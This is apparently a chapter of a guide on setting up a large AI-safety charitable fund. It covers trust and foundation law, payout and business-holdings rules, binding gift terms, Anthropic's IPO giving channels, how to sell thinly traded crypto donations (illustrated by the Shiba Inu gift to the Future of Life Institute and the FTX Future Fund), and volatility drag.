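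| Private foundation | The trust or corporation that has the status | As for that trust or corporation | 5% a year | Deduction up to 30% of income for cash, 20% for shares; 1.39% tax on investment income | Tax authority (under extra rules), state attorney general |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity | The sponsoring charity | None | Deduction up to 60% for cash, 30% for shares; usually no tax on investment income | Sponsor's board, tax authority, state attorney general |
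| Supporting organisation | The organisation | Its board, as long as it still serves the charity it supports | None for most; at least 3.5% for one type | As for a donor-advised fund | The supported charity, tax authority, state attorney general |
| Company-owned LLC | The company, through the LLC | The company's board | None | No deduction until the money reaches a charity | The company's directors and shareholders |

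For mission drift, the biggest difference between a charitable trust and a nonprofit corporation is who can change the purpose. Trustees have to follow the trust document or go to court, while a corporation's directors can usually amend its articles, the founding document, by a vote. Courts set limits on this. The articles of the Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles committed it to running a hospital, and in 1977 a California appeals court stopped its directors from leasing out the building and spending the rent on clinics. Other states may be more lenient, and somebody has to notice and sue. A founder who prefers a corporation can give it a single "member", roughly the nonprofit version of a shareholder, and require that member's consent to any amendment. The protector could be that member.

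Donors to a donor-advised fund have the least control. Malcolm and Emily Fairbairn gave Fidelity Charitable 1.93 million shares of a small technology company, Energous, in the last days of 2017. Fidelity Charitable sold all of them in one afternoon, and the price fell sharply. The Fairbairns sued, saying Fidelity Charitable's staff had promised to sell gradually, but a federal judge ruled against the couple in 2021. A founder could put the example fund's $600 million of shares into a donor-advised fund within days, and the sponsor could then sell them whenever it liked.

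A supporting organisation exists to help one or more named public charities. Its donor gets the better deduction but is not allowed to control it. This form could suit someone who trusts a particular university or hospital. In AI safety, none of the main funders is twenty years old, so it would tie a long-lived fund to an organisation that might close before the fund does.

An LLC, or limited liability company, is a business form that a person or a company can own. Its main attraction is that it can spend freely on politics. Charities of every kind must stay out of election campaigns, and private foundations face a penalty tax if they pay for lobbying, though they can give general support to public charities that lobby within limits. These rules restrict what a charitable fund can do to promote laws on advanced AI. The founder could avoid these limits by keeping some money, perhaps $20 million,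 outside the charity and paying for campaigns personally, without a tax deduction.

A charitable trust with private foundation status looks best for the example fund. It has the strictest rules, but the founder wants a purpose that seven trustees can't quietly vote away. The drawbacks are a smaller deduction, a small yearly tax and federal rules on payout, business holdings and dealings between the foundation and its founder. For instance, the founder can't buy the shares back from the fund, even at a fair price.

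### The 5% payout rule

Congress introduced a minimum payout for private foundations in 1969, cut it to 5% in 1976 and gave the rule its present form in 1981. Each year the foundation averages the market value of its investments, subtracts 1.5% as an allowance for working cash, and multiplies the result by 5%. For a $1 billion fund this comes to $49.25 million, less any tax the fund paid on its investment income. The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend that amount. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the grant programme count towards it, but investment managers' fees don't. If the foundation falls short, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and 100% if it still doesn't distribute the money.

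The time lag can hurt a fund that holds volatile assets and pays only the minimum. Suppose the example fund averages $1 billion in assets in 2027 and spends nothing that year. In January 2028 a crash in its shares and cryptocurrency leaves it with $420 million. The fund must still pay out about $49 million, or 12% of its remaining assets, by December.

The plan to spend $104 million a year avoids this trap because it exceeds the required minimum. The surplus also counts toward the minimum for up to five years afterward. Without this carryover, the $200 million reserve would have to pay out about $10 million a year once the main fund was spent. The surplus from 2036 would probably cover 2037 to 2041, so the trustees could leave the reserve untouched until its final date.

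The 5% rule has a loophole that could let the fund drift from its purpose. A private foundation's grant to a donor-advised fund counts towards the 5%, even though the money may then stay there for decades. Trustees who no longer wanted to follow the purpose clause could move the foundation's money into a donor-advised fund one grant at a time, then recommend grants from it under the sponsor's much looser terms. The trust document should forbid such transfers.

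### Limits on owning a business

Before 1969 some families kept control of a company by giving its shares to a foundation they ran. Congress responded by limiting foundations' business holdings. A private foundation and its insiders (its large donors, its managers, their families and companies they control) may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if an unrelated person has effective control. If a gift puts a foundation over the limit, it normally has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more if the holding is unusually large or complex. After that the foundation owes a tax of 10% of the excess each year, and 200% if it still doesn't sell. The same limit covers donor-advised funds.

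A foundation that owns no more than 2% of a company is exempt from the limit, however much its insiders own. The example fund's $600 million of shares would be less than 2% of a company worth more than $30 billion, so the limit is irrelevant for a leading AI company.

If the company were worth only $2 billion, the fund would own 30% and would have to sell a third of its shares. If the founder and their family had also kept 15%, the fund could keep only 5%, or $100 million, and would have to sell the other $500 million. The fund would then lose most of the votes the founder had hoped to use to make the company more careful.

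Donors can keep a whole company in charitable hands. Since 2018 a foundation may own 100% of a business if it didn't buy the shares, all the profits go to charity and the business runs independently. Congress wrote this exception with the food company Newman's Own in mind. Yvon Chouinard, who founded the clothing company Patagonia, took a different route with his family in 2022. They gave the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a trust set up to protect the company's values and the other 98% to a nonprofit that can lobby, and they got no income tax deduction.

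### Limits on saving up income

A law that makes a fund spend money each year also stops it from copying Franklin's plan. English law limits saving directly. Under the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, a charitable trust may add its income to its capital for only 21 years, or for the founder's lifetime if the trust document provides for that. After that period, trustees must spend the income as it arrives unless a court or the Charity Commission has allowed otherwise. At 5% a year, 21 years of saving multiplies a fund by 2.8, compared with 131 for Franklin's century. Farrer's National Fund could keep saving from 1928 because Parliament had passed a law in 1927 for gifts meant to reduce the national debt.

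The 21-year limit covers only income. If a company pays no dividends and its shares rise, the gain is capital, and trustees can let it grow for as long as they like. The limit might therefore never affect an English trust that holds shares in a fast-growing AI company.

American states mostly leave judges to decide whether a plan to save up income is reasonable. Pennsylvania's courts had to decide this for Jonathan Holdeen's 500- and 1,000-year trusts, which he hoped would eventually pay for the state's government so that its citizens would need no taxes. At 4% a year, his $2.8 million would grow to about $920 trillion after 500 years, more than all the world's households own today. In 1979 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the accumulation was unreasonable. The trusts then had to release income, part of which has since paid for a programme for poor people in India run by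 the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious body.

Holdeen had drafted the documents himself over three decades, but the judges objected to the plan's effect, not to a drafting mistake, which suggests that better wording would not have saved it. These limits don't affect a fund that plans to spend its money within ten or fifteen years, but they may force patient philanthropists to rely on a donor-advised fund or on capital growth.

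### When the law changes

Governments can also change the rules after the founder has made the gift. American universities paid no general tax on endowment income until 2017, when Congress imposed 1.4% on the richest private ones. In July 2025 Congress raised the top rate to 8%. Under the new scale, which applied to tax years starting in 2026, a university pays:

- 1.4% if it has $500,000 to $750,000 of endowment per student;
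- 4% if it has more than $750,000 and up to $2 million;
- 8% above that.

Universities with fewer than 3,000 paying students are now exempt.

The House of Representatives had also voted to raise the tax on private foundations from 1.39% of investment income to as much as 10% for those with at least $5 billion in assets. A foundation the size of the example fund would have paid 5%. The Senate dropped the increase, but a later Congress could revive it.

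A 5% tax would cost little in an ordinary year. If the fund earned 5% on its investments, the tax would take 0.25% of its assets, compared with 0.07% now. It would cost much more in the year the trustees sold the founder's shares. A private foundation calculates its taxable gain from what the donor originally paid, which for an early employee may be close to nothing, so almost the whole $600 million would count as income that year. The tax would be about $8 million at today's rate and $30 million at 5%, which is another reason to sell early.

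AI safety donors may attract more political attention than most. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticized the movement, and that a former official circulated a 2010 blog post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an example of the movement's "insane beliefs". A founder can write a clause that lets trustees move the fund to another state, but that gives no protection from Congress, whereas spending the money sooner does.

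### Pledges and completed gifts

These rules apply only once a charity has the money, and a pledge is a promise to give. The gift is complete, and the tax deduction arises, when the donor has handed over the property and kept no power to take it back.

Some pledges are legally enforceable, but it is hard to predict which. Mary Yates Johnston promised Allegheny College $5,000, payable after her death, paid $1,000 early and then changed her mind. In 1927 New York's highest court made her estate pay the rest, because the college had accepted the money on terms that obliged it to set up a memorial fund in her name. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to his synagogue. He had made the promise in front of witnesses, but the congregation had done nothing in reliance on it beyond planning a library. The Giving Pledge, through which billionaires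 promise to give away most of their wealth, is explicitly a moral commitment with no legal force.

If the example fund's founder makes a binding personal pledge of $10 million to a research group, the fund can't pay it, because paying a donor's personal debt counts as self-dealing.

A completed gift can sometimes be reclaimed. After FTX failed, its bankruptcy estate asked charities to return money that had come from the company and its executives, and Effective Ventures, an organisation that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to give back about $27 million. The risk is small for a founder who is solvent when making the gift and earned the shares honestly.

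### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic's stock market listing in November produced promises of about $250 billion at the $83 offer price, through three channels that differ greatly in how binding they are.

Anthropic has set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned LLC. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company was committing 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the LLC's shares for lobbying or political giving.

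*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had contributed 846.8 million shares to the LLC, citing the S-1, the document a company files before listing. But Anthropic owns the LLC, so in substance it still owns the shares. If Anthropic were sold or went bankrupt, the shares would be among its assets. No attorney general supervises them as charitable property. Anthropic has promised more detail on governance in the coming months but has not announced a timetable for payments.

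For now, the fund is governed through the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through another LLC, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with employees, can overrule the trust. That leaves people outside the company with little say over the fund.

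Faisal (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* that Anthropic describes the fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. Their legal positions are nearly opposite, since the OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board. Faisal also counted a $200 million study of AI's effects on jobs as the fund's first commitment, but in its announcement Anthropic says it had already committed that money and presents the fund as a way to do something bolder.

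Employees are the second channel. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its equity donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. It reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch, as summarised by Faisal, estimated that the pledges were worth about $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion, or 2.3 matching dollars per dollar pledged. If every pledge is matched at one of these two rates, about two thirds of the pledged value gets the higher rate.

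Most of this money isn't available yet. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. The lock-up, a ban on selling after a listing, lasts up to 180 days from 18 November, or until 17 May 2027, and may end sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results. The match comes in Class N shares, which have no vote but generally convert to ordinary shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

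This channel seems the most likely to result in actual donations, because charity loses four dollars for each dollar that an employee on the higher rate keeps by backing out. The money may still take a long time to reach working charities, because Anthropic's partners include donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy, whose accounts have no required payout. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told the Associated Press that younger donors give faster. He has a business interest in saying so, but he may be right about people who expect AI to change the world within a few years.

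The founders' own promise is the largest and the weakest. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In the S-1 the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. As Canelakes noted, the founders also face the longest lock-up, up to 365 days, though some of their shares can be released after about 180. Securities lawyers would want the word "revocable" in such a document whether or not the founders mean to give, so it isn't a sign of bad faith. But an AI safety organisation that hires staff because it expects this money is relying on the founders' intentions.

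The business-holdings limit will affect how the founders give. Eighty per cent of one founder's stake is a bit over 1% of the company, which is under the 2% limit. If all seven put their shares into one private foundation, it would hold 8% or more, and its donors would control over half the votes. The foundation would then have to sell nearly everything above 2% within five years (ten at most). Seven separate foundations, each with its own board, could keep their shares for much longer. Public charities face no such limit, although donor-advised funds do.

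Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna went further than a pledge. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit from it personally. Under the usual rules, they can't take the shares back. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders can't check who controls it or what purpose it must serve.

Anthropic has begun one smaller gift that resembles an ordinary charitable payment. In November it promised $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund for Bay Area nonprofits at the San Francisco Foundation, the former trustee of the Buck Trust. The first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local causes. The foundation will own the rest once it arrives.

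### Terms that make a gift binding

The example fund's founder can do better than any of these with a few pages of drafting. The main document is the gift agreement, a contract between the donor and the fund that accompanies the transfer, and four of its terms matter most.

The founder should transfer the property irrevocably and keep no power to amend the purpose or reclaim the money. The founder can still hold the ten-year veto in the amendment clause, because it lets them block a change but not make one. The founder should also deliver the property when signing the agreement. If the shares stay in the founder's brokerage account, the agreement is only a contract, and the fund would have to sue to collect. If a lock-up bars gifts, the founder can sign a binding pledge and deliver the cash and cryptocurrency now, then hand over the shares on the day the lock-up ends. The founder's will should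 repeat the pledge in case the founder dies before then.

Staged payments give trustees a continuing reason to meet the donor's conditions. In 2006, Warren Buffett committed to yearly gifts of shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, to the Gates Foundation. He earmarked 10 million shares and gave 5% of the remaining balance each year, on the condition that Bill or Melinda Gates remained alive and active in the foundation, that it kept its legal status, and that it spent each gift on top of its normal 5% payout. The commitment covered only Buffett's lifetime. In 2024, after giving the foundation roughly $40 billion, he said that it would get nothing more after his death and that his children would decide where the rest of his fortune went.

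If the founder gives in stages, the later payments might never come. If the $1 billion were paid in five yearly payments of $200 million, and each year there was a 5% chance that death, divorce, bankruptcy or a change of mind would stop the remaining payments, the fund could expect about $905 million. Losing nearly a tenth of the money to keep some leverage over trustees for four years seems unwise when the founder will be there to watch them anyway. Stages make more sense for grants that the fund itself makes, and for a donor giving to an organisation run by strangers.

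A gift-over sends the money to a different charity if the trustees break a stated condition. John Kendrick, a cloth merchant who died in 1624, left £7,500 to the town of Reading, mainly for a workhouse that would employ the poor. His will gave the property to Christ's Hospital, a school in London, if the town neglected his terms. The town neglected them, and in 1849 a court gave the property to the school. Isabella Stewart Gardner's will required that everything in her Boston art museum be sold for the benefit of Harvard if the trustees rearranged the collection. After thieves took thirteen works in 1990, the museum left the empty frames hanging. The Barnes Foundation's governing document also required its paintings to stay in place, but it named no other charity to receive them if the trustees broke that condition, and the paintings were eventually moved.

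The money should pass to a charity, not back to the founder's family. If there is more than a negligible chance that the property will return to the donor, the tax authority can refuse the deduction, and heirs would gain if the fund failed. The condition also has to be narrow enough that honest trustees won't trigger it by accident. For the example fund, the condition might be that the trustees accepted money from an AI company, or spent more than 10% of a year's grants outside the current rank of the purpose clause, and did not correct the breach within a year of a written warning.

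The agreement should name the protector as the enforcer who gives that warning, with a right to see the accounts and every grant file, and a right to go to court without asking the attorney general. Whether the founder can also sue depends on the state. The trustees mustn't control the enforcer's budget. The founder could put $10 million into a separate trust, where a 5% return would pay for about $500,000 of staff and lawyers a year. The protector shouldn't be the charity that receives the gift-over, because it would then earn up to $1 billion by finding a breach. Since the protector may die or close before the fund does, the document needs to name a successor, and a court or other outside body to choose another if the successor declines.

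## Accepting and selling cryptocurrency

The quoted value of the example fund's cryptocurrency is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens the fund holds. That trade may have been for only a few hundred dollars, so the fund may not be able to sell all $200 million at the same price. The difference would be small for bitcoin or ether, which trade in billions of dollars a day, but with a thinly traded token the fund could receive only a fifth of the quoted value.

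### What a large sale does to the price

Many small tokens trade on automated exchanges. These are programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that hold a pool of the token and a pool of dollars (usually a second token pegged to the dollar). A common type keeps the number of tokens, x, multiplied by the number of dollars, y, constant:

x · y = k

The quoted price is y/x, so at that price both sides of the pool have the same value, P. Suppose someone sells tokens worth D at the quoted price. The token side grows from P to P + D, measured at the old price. To keep the product constant, the dollar side must shrink from P to P²/(P + D). The seller gets the difference:

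P − P²/(P + D) = P·D / (P + D)

If the example fund sold $200 million of tokens into a pool with $50 million on each side, it would get 50 × 200 / 250, or $40 million. The price would fall to (50/250)², or 4% of where it started.

| Tokens sold, at the quoted price | Cash received | Share of quoted value | Price afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $4.5m | 91% | 83% |
| $25m | $16.7m | 67% | 44% |
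| $50m | $25m | 50% | 25% |
| $100m | $33.3m | 33% | 11% |
| $200m | $40m | 20% | 4% |

The fund could never take out more than the $50 million in the pool, however many tokens it sold. On exchanges that match individual buyers and sellers, a large sale also uses up the highest bids first and then moves to lower ones. The formula describes the worst case, in which the trustees sell everything at once in one place and nobody reacts.

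### Selling in stages, to a dealer or through a market maker

Splitting the sale into ten $20 million parts sold in quick succession would still raise $40 million in total. Waiting between sales would raise more, because other traders would have time to buy the cheaper tokens and push the price back up. If the pool recovers fully each time, each of the ten sales raises 50 × 20 / 70, or $14.3 million, for a total of $143 million. Fifty-two weekly sales would raise $186 million.

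Waiting is risky because the token may lose value in the meantime. The next table assumes that the pool recovers after each sale, but to a price that is itself falling. (The pool also holds fewer dollars as the price drops.)

| Trend in the token's price | One sale | Ten weekly sales | 52 weekly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $40m | $143m | $186m |
| Falls 1% a week | $40m | $137m | $146m |
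| Falls 3% a week | $40m | $127m | $96m |

A token that falls 3% a week loses about 80% in a year, which is not unusual for small cryptocurrencies. In these examples, selling over a year could bring in $96 million to $186 million, while selling over ten weeks gives a much narrower range. The larger assumption is that new buyers will keep arriving with more than $100 million in total. If they don't, the proceeds fall back towards $40 million.

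The trustees could also sell over the counter, meaning directly to a dealer at a negotiated price. A dealer who offered 30% below the quoted price would pay $140 million at once, about what the ten-week sale raises if the price holds. The fund would gain certainty about the proceeds. The dealer would have to resell the tokens in the same thin market and will set the discount accordingly. Most dealers would probably take only part of a holding four times the size of the pool's dollar side.

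Market makers are firms that constantly offer to buy and sell an asset and profit from the gap between the two prices. The trustees could hire one to sell on the fund's behalf in small orders across several exchanges, and should pay it a plain fee. Some market makers instead ask to borrow tokens with an option to buy them at a fixed price, which would give the firm most of the gain if the token rose and leave the fund with the loss if it fell.

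### The Shiba Inu gift

An anonymous developer, Ryoshi, created the Shiba Inu token (SHIB) in August 2020 and gave half of the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Ryoshi wrote that SHIB would survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. By May 2021 a craze for joke currencies had pushed the quoted value of Buterin's coins into the billions of dollars, and he began giving them away.

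On 12 May 2021, Vitalik Buterin sent over 50 trillion SHIB and other joke tokens, worth $1.2 billion at quoted prices, to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's COVID-19 crisis. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported the next day, in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, that SHIB had fallen by 33% and two of the other tokens by 44% and 57%. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told them the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion coins and advised the fund to sell slowly.

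Some of Buterin's other gifts that month were in ether, which charities could sell at close to the quoted price. Commenters on *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed gifts of about $4 million in ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing. The Methuselah gift was almost entirely in Dogelon Mars, the joke token that fell by 57%. One commenter, from a group that had tried to reach Buterin, wrote that he donated less than two days after the group started discussing it, but wasn't sure the group had influenced him.

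Another block of tokens went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. FLI valued its non-cash gifts at $665.9 million in its 2021 tax return, which is itemized in Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute*. It had received $0.5 million in contributions the year before.

Buterin later said he had expected the institute to turn the tokens into $10 million to $25 million. The formula gives that amount for a single sale into a pool with $10 million to $26 million on each side. The institute ended up with about $500 million, at least twenty times as much. Raising that in one sale would have required a pool with $2 billion on each side. The formula leaves out new demand. Days after the gifts, Buterin destroyed about 410 trillion of his remaining coins, so buyers no longer had to fear that he would sell them, and SHIB rose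 to a record price that October.

A founder shouldn't plan on this happening again. SHIB earns nothing, so the money came from other buyers, and coins bought at the October 2021 peak had lost about 90% of their value by the end of 2022. Some donors and trustees will object to funding a charity that way.

The institute's accounts show that the $500 million was the institute's alone, though some reports describe it as a total shared with CryptoRelief. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, and subtracting that from the $665.9 million leaves $542 million. The institute's net assets rose from $2.4 million to $537 million that year. CryptoRelief had separately collected about $430 million by October 2021, so the two charities together had received far more than $500 million.

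"Cashed out" overstates it, though, because at the end of 2021 the institute held only $78 million in cash, plus $335 million in what it called other securities and $124 million in other assets.

### Where the money went

Nearly all of it left the Future of Life Institute's accounts during 2022. The figures come from the institute's *2023 financial statement*, and the breakdown of grants comes from Kindora's database entry on its giving, *Future of Life Institute*.

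| 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537.1m |
| Dividends, interest and donations | +$4.4m |
| Loss on investments | −$150.8m |
| Grant to set up the Lightcone Foundation | −$162.6m |
| Grant to set up the Future of Life Foundation | −$25.0m |
| Other grants | −$185.1m |
| The institute's own programmes and administration | −$6.3m |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $11.6m |

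The institute's investment loss was 28% of what it had at the start of the year, while US shares fell by about 18%. Selling a token doesn't protect a fund if the proceeds go into other risky assets. Kindora's list covers only a small part of the $185 million in other grants.

The Lightcone Foundation (not the Lightcone Commons in the table of funders) is a supporting organisation for the Future of Life Foundation. According to Siviq, a site that republishes tax returns, all four of Lightcone's directors in 2022 were also directors of the institute, including the AI safety funder Jaan Tallinn, and Lightcone counted one of them as independent. It put $10 million of the money into a donor-advised fund in its first year.

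Lightcone now provides most of the institute's funding. It gave the institute $4.25 million in 2023, $21 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor provided 99% of its revenue, and that it ended the year with $4.3 million of its own. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* gives Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million. Buterin's gift therefore still works as an endowment, but it is held by a separate organisation with much the same people in charge.

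### The quarrel over politics

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that people kept linking him to the institute's policy campaigns because of his old donation. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reported his main point, that the donation had given him no say in the institute's decisions and did not mean he agreed with them.

He also disagreed with the institute's direction. According to a summary on the website of the exchange MEXC, the institute had moved from a broad plan for reducing existential risks to cultural and political action. Buterin feared that enforcing biosafety restrictions through politics could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change. He would rather fund defensive technology that everyone can use, such as secure hardware and early detection of pandemics. He did support some of the institute's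 recent work.

The Future of Life Institute maintains that its board, not Buterin, is responsible for its policies. The *Finances* page on its website calls the gift "unconditional" and states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The institute can also fairly argue that its political work was public. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), its president, Max Tegmark, and executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that its AI policy work had begun in 2017 and was growing. In 2022 it spent about 15% of its $4.4 million budget on advocacy in Brussels and the United States.

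The Future of Life Institute's marketing and communications spending rose from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, according to its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and the later accounts. This is only a rough measure of political activity, since some of the money may have paid for ordinary publicity. Grants to other charities were still the largest item in 2025, at $26.7 million.

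This is hard to call mission drift. The institute's mission is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks, and lobbying for AI laws fits that as well as research does. Its 2021 accounts list no donor restrictions. But the plan that Buterin read before giving was good evidence of his intent, and the institute has moved away from the methods in that plan. He could have made the plan a condition of the gift, but he had little reason to take the trouble because he expected the gift to be worth $25 million at most.

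### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, for work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term problems. By September it had committed about $160 million, which made it one of the largest funders in the field.

The Future Fund had no endowment. It relied on FTX and its sister firm, the trading company Alameda Research, for money as grants came due. Much of the two firms' apparent wealth was in thinly traded tokens, including FTT, which FTX had created. In early November 2022 a rival exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its FTT. The price fell by about 80% in a day, and FTX's customers rushed to make withdrawals, but the exchange didn't have the money. FTX declared bankruptcy that month (Fortune, *Elon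 Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, 2022).

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the filing, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired people. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited those who had lost funding to apply for help, but it had also lost a fellow funder and was reconsidering its own budget.

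Recipients who had been paid risked having to return the money. In the United States, a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments made in the two years before the filing if the payer meant to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. State laws often extend this period to about four years. Good faith protects a recipient only up to the value of what it gave in exchange, and a charity usually gives nothing. The law protects many ordinary donations by individuals, broadly those up to 15% of the donor's yearly income, but not gifts from companies.

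The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, soon announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed in 2023 to return $550,000. Both sums were much smaller than the about $27 million from Effective Ventures.

If FTX had funded an endowment, its grantees would not have faced broken promises, but the bankruptcy estate could have tried to recover the endowment, as it did with the grants.

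### Two ways to pace spending

MIRI received a second gift in May 2021, worth about $15.6 million, from an anonymous donor. It came in MKR, a token that gives its holders votes in the lending system MakerDAO. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million a year through 2024, with the rest available from 2025. Spending the maximum for four years would leave about $5.6 million.

A term that limits how fast a charity can spend a crypto donation stops it from expanding quickly on a windfall and then having to shrink. The charity can still sell the tokens on the first day, which mattered for MKR because it lost most of its value by the end of 2022.

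The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a reason to keep its cryptocurrency. It held about $970 million in October 2024, of which roughly 80% was in crypto, almost all of it ether. In June 2025 it published a treasury policy based on two numbers, yearly spending as a share of the treasury (A) and the number of years of spending to hold in ordinary money (B):

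target reserve in ordinary money = A × B × total treasury

The foundation set A at 15% and B at 2.5 years, so the reserve should be 37.5% of the treasury. It plans to lower A to 5% over about five years. Every quarter it compares the reserve with the target and decides how much ether to sell over the next three months.

Suppose the foundation holds $375 million in ordinary money and $625 million in ether. If the price of ether doubles, the treasury grows to $1.625 billion, the target for ordinary money rises to $609 million, and the foundation sells $234 million of ether. If the price halves, the treasury falls to $688 million and the target to $258 million. The foundation then already has more ordinary money than it needs, so it doesn't have to sell ether at the lower price. Its yearly budget, at 15% of the treasury, would still drop from $150 million to $103 million.

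An AI safety fund has no such reason to own a particular token. Keeping one also adds volatility drag, the compound growth lost to price swings. MIRI's arrangement of selling quickly and then spending slowly suits the example fund better. The foundation's rule would be useful only for tokens the trustees couldn't sell at first.

### An acceptance policy for the example fund

The trustees should adopt a written policy before the founder transfers any tokens, and apply it to later donors too.

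The policy should start with the donor's solvency. Trustees should ask for a signed statement of assets and debts, find out where the tokens came from, and check for lawsuits, loans secured on the tokens and unpaid tax. A donor whose wealth is mostly in one company's own token needs closer checks, as the collapse of FTX showed. If doubts remain but the trustees still want the gift, they could sell the tokens and hold the proceeds in government bonds for four years before spending them. If they aren't willing to wait that long, they should probably refuse the gift.

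Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, can take everything in it. The fund could hire a regulated custodian, or require any three of five keyholders to approve each transfer. If each keyholder independently had a 2% chance a year of losing their key, a wallet with one key would have a 2% chance a year of becoming unusable, and the shared wallet about 0.008%. The shared wallet's real risk is higher because keyholders can make the same mistake or fall for the same fraud. The keyholders should work for different organisations and send a small test transfer before the founder moves the rest of the cryptocurrency.

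Trustees should record both the quoted value of the tokens and an estimate of what a sale would raise, and budget only on the estimate. If they treated the tokens as worth $200 million, they would overstate what the fund can afford and possibly also the 5% it must pay out. Donors of more than $5,000 in crypto need an independent appraisal to claim a US tax deduction, and a charity that sells such property within three years of receiving it must report the price to the IRS. A gift of crypto to a private foundation usually earns a deduction only for what the donor originally paid, which may be very little. Giving the tokens to a public charity could earn a much larger deduction, but the founder would lose control over the money.

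A ten-week sale looks reasonable for the $200 million. Selling some tokens every day, in amounts that a market maker thinks the market can absorb, should do a little better than selling once a week. The trustees should first get quotes from at least three dealers and accept one for any part of the holding if it beats the expected proceeds from selling that part gradually. They should fix the timetable in advance and allow a pause only if an exchange fails or trading stops, not because someone expects the price to recover. They should also keep the details private until the sale is over, because traders who know a large seller's schedule can sell ahead of it. The founder, trustees and staff must not trade the token until then.

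If the sale raised about $135 million instead of $200 million, the ten-year plan would fund about $95 million of grants a year instead of $104 million. Until the sale is finished, the trustees should assume they will get half the quoted value or less.

Before the first sale, the founder and trustees should also sign a statement of the money's purpose, made up of the purpose clause and any plan or budget that persuaded the founder to give. They should agree what happens if the sale raises far more or less than expected. For the Shiba Inu gift, one sentence could have been enough. For example, it could have required the institute to spend the first $25 million on the plan Buterin had read and to agree a written plan with him for anything above that. Instead, the institute held $500 million with no restrictions, and Buterin could only make requests about how it was spent.

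## Investing the fund and setting the yearly payout

After the trustees sell the cryptocurrency, the example fund has about $935 million, $600 million of it in one company's shares. Even if those shares are expected to return 10% a year after inflation, much more than the market as a whole, the fund would probably lose money by keeping them.

### Volatility drag

A share that is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 50% each year has an average annual return of 10%. But after one good year and one bad one, $100 becomes $100 × 1.7 × 0.5 = $85, a loss of 7.8% a year.

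Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, and for this share it is 60%. Volatility drag is the amount by which price swings lower compound growth below the average return. To derive it, take the logarithm of each year's growth, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. For a return r,

ln(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2

The average of r is μ. The average of r² is σ² + μ², where σ is the volatility, and μ² is small enough to ignore (0.01 against 0.36 here). So

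compound growth ≈ μ − σ²/2

| | One AI share | Diversified portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return (μ) | 10% | 6% |
| Volatility (σ) | 60% | 15% |
| Volatility drag (σ²/2) | 18% | 1.1% |
| Compound growth | −8% | +4.9% |
| $600m after ten years, middle outcome | $270m | $980m |

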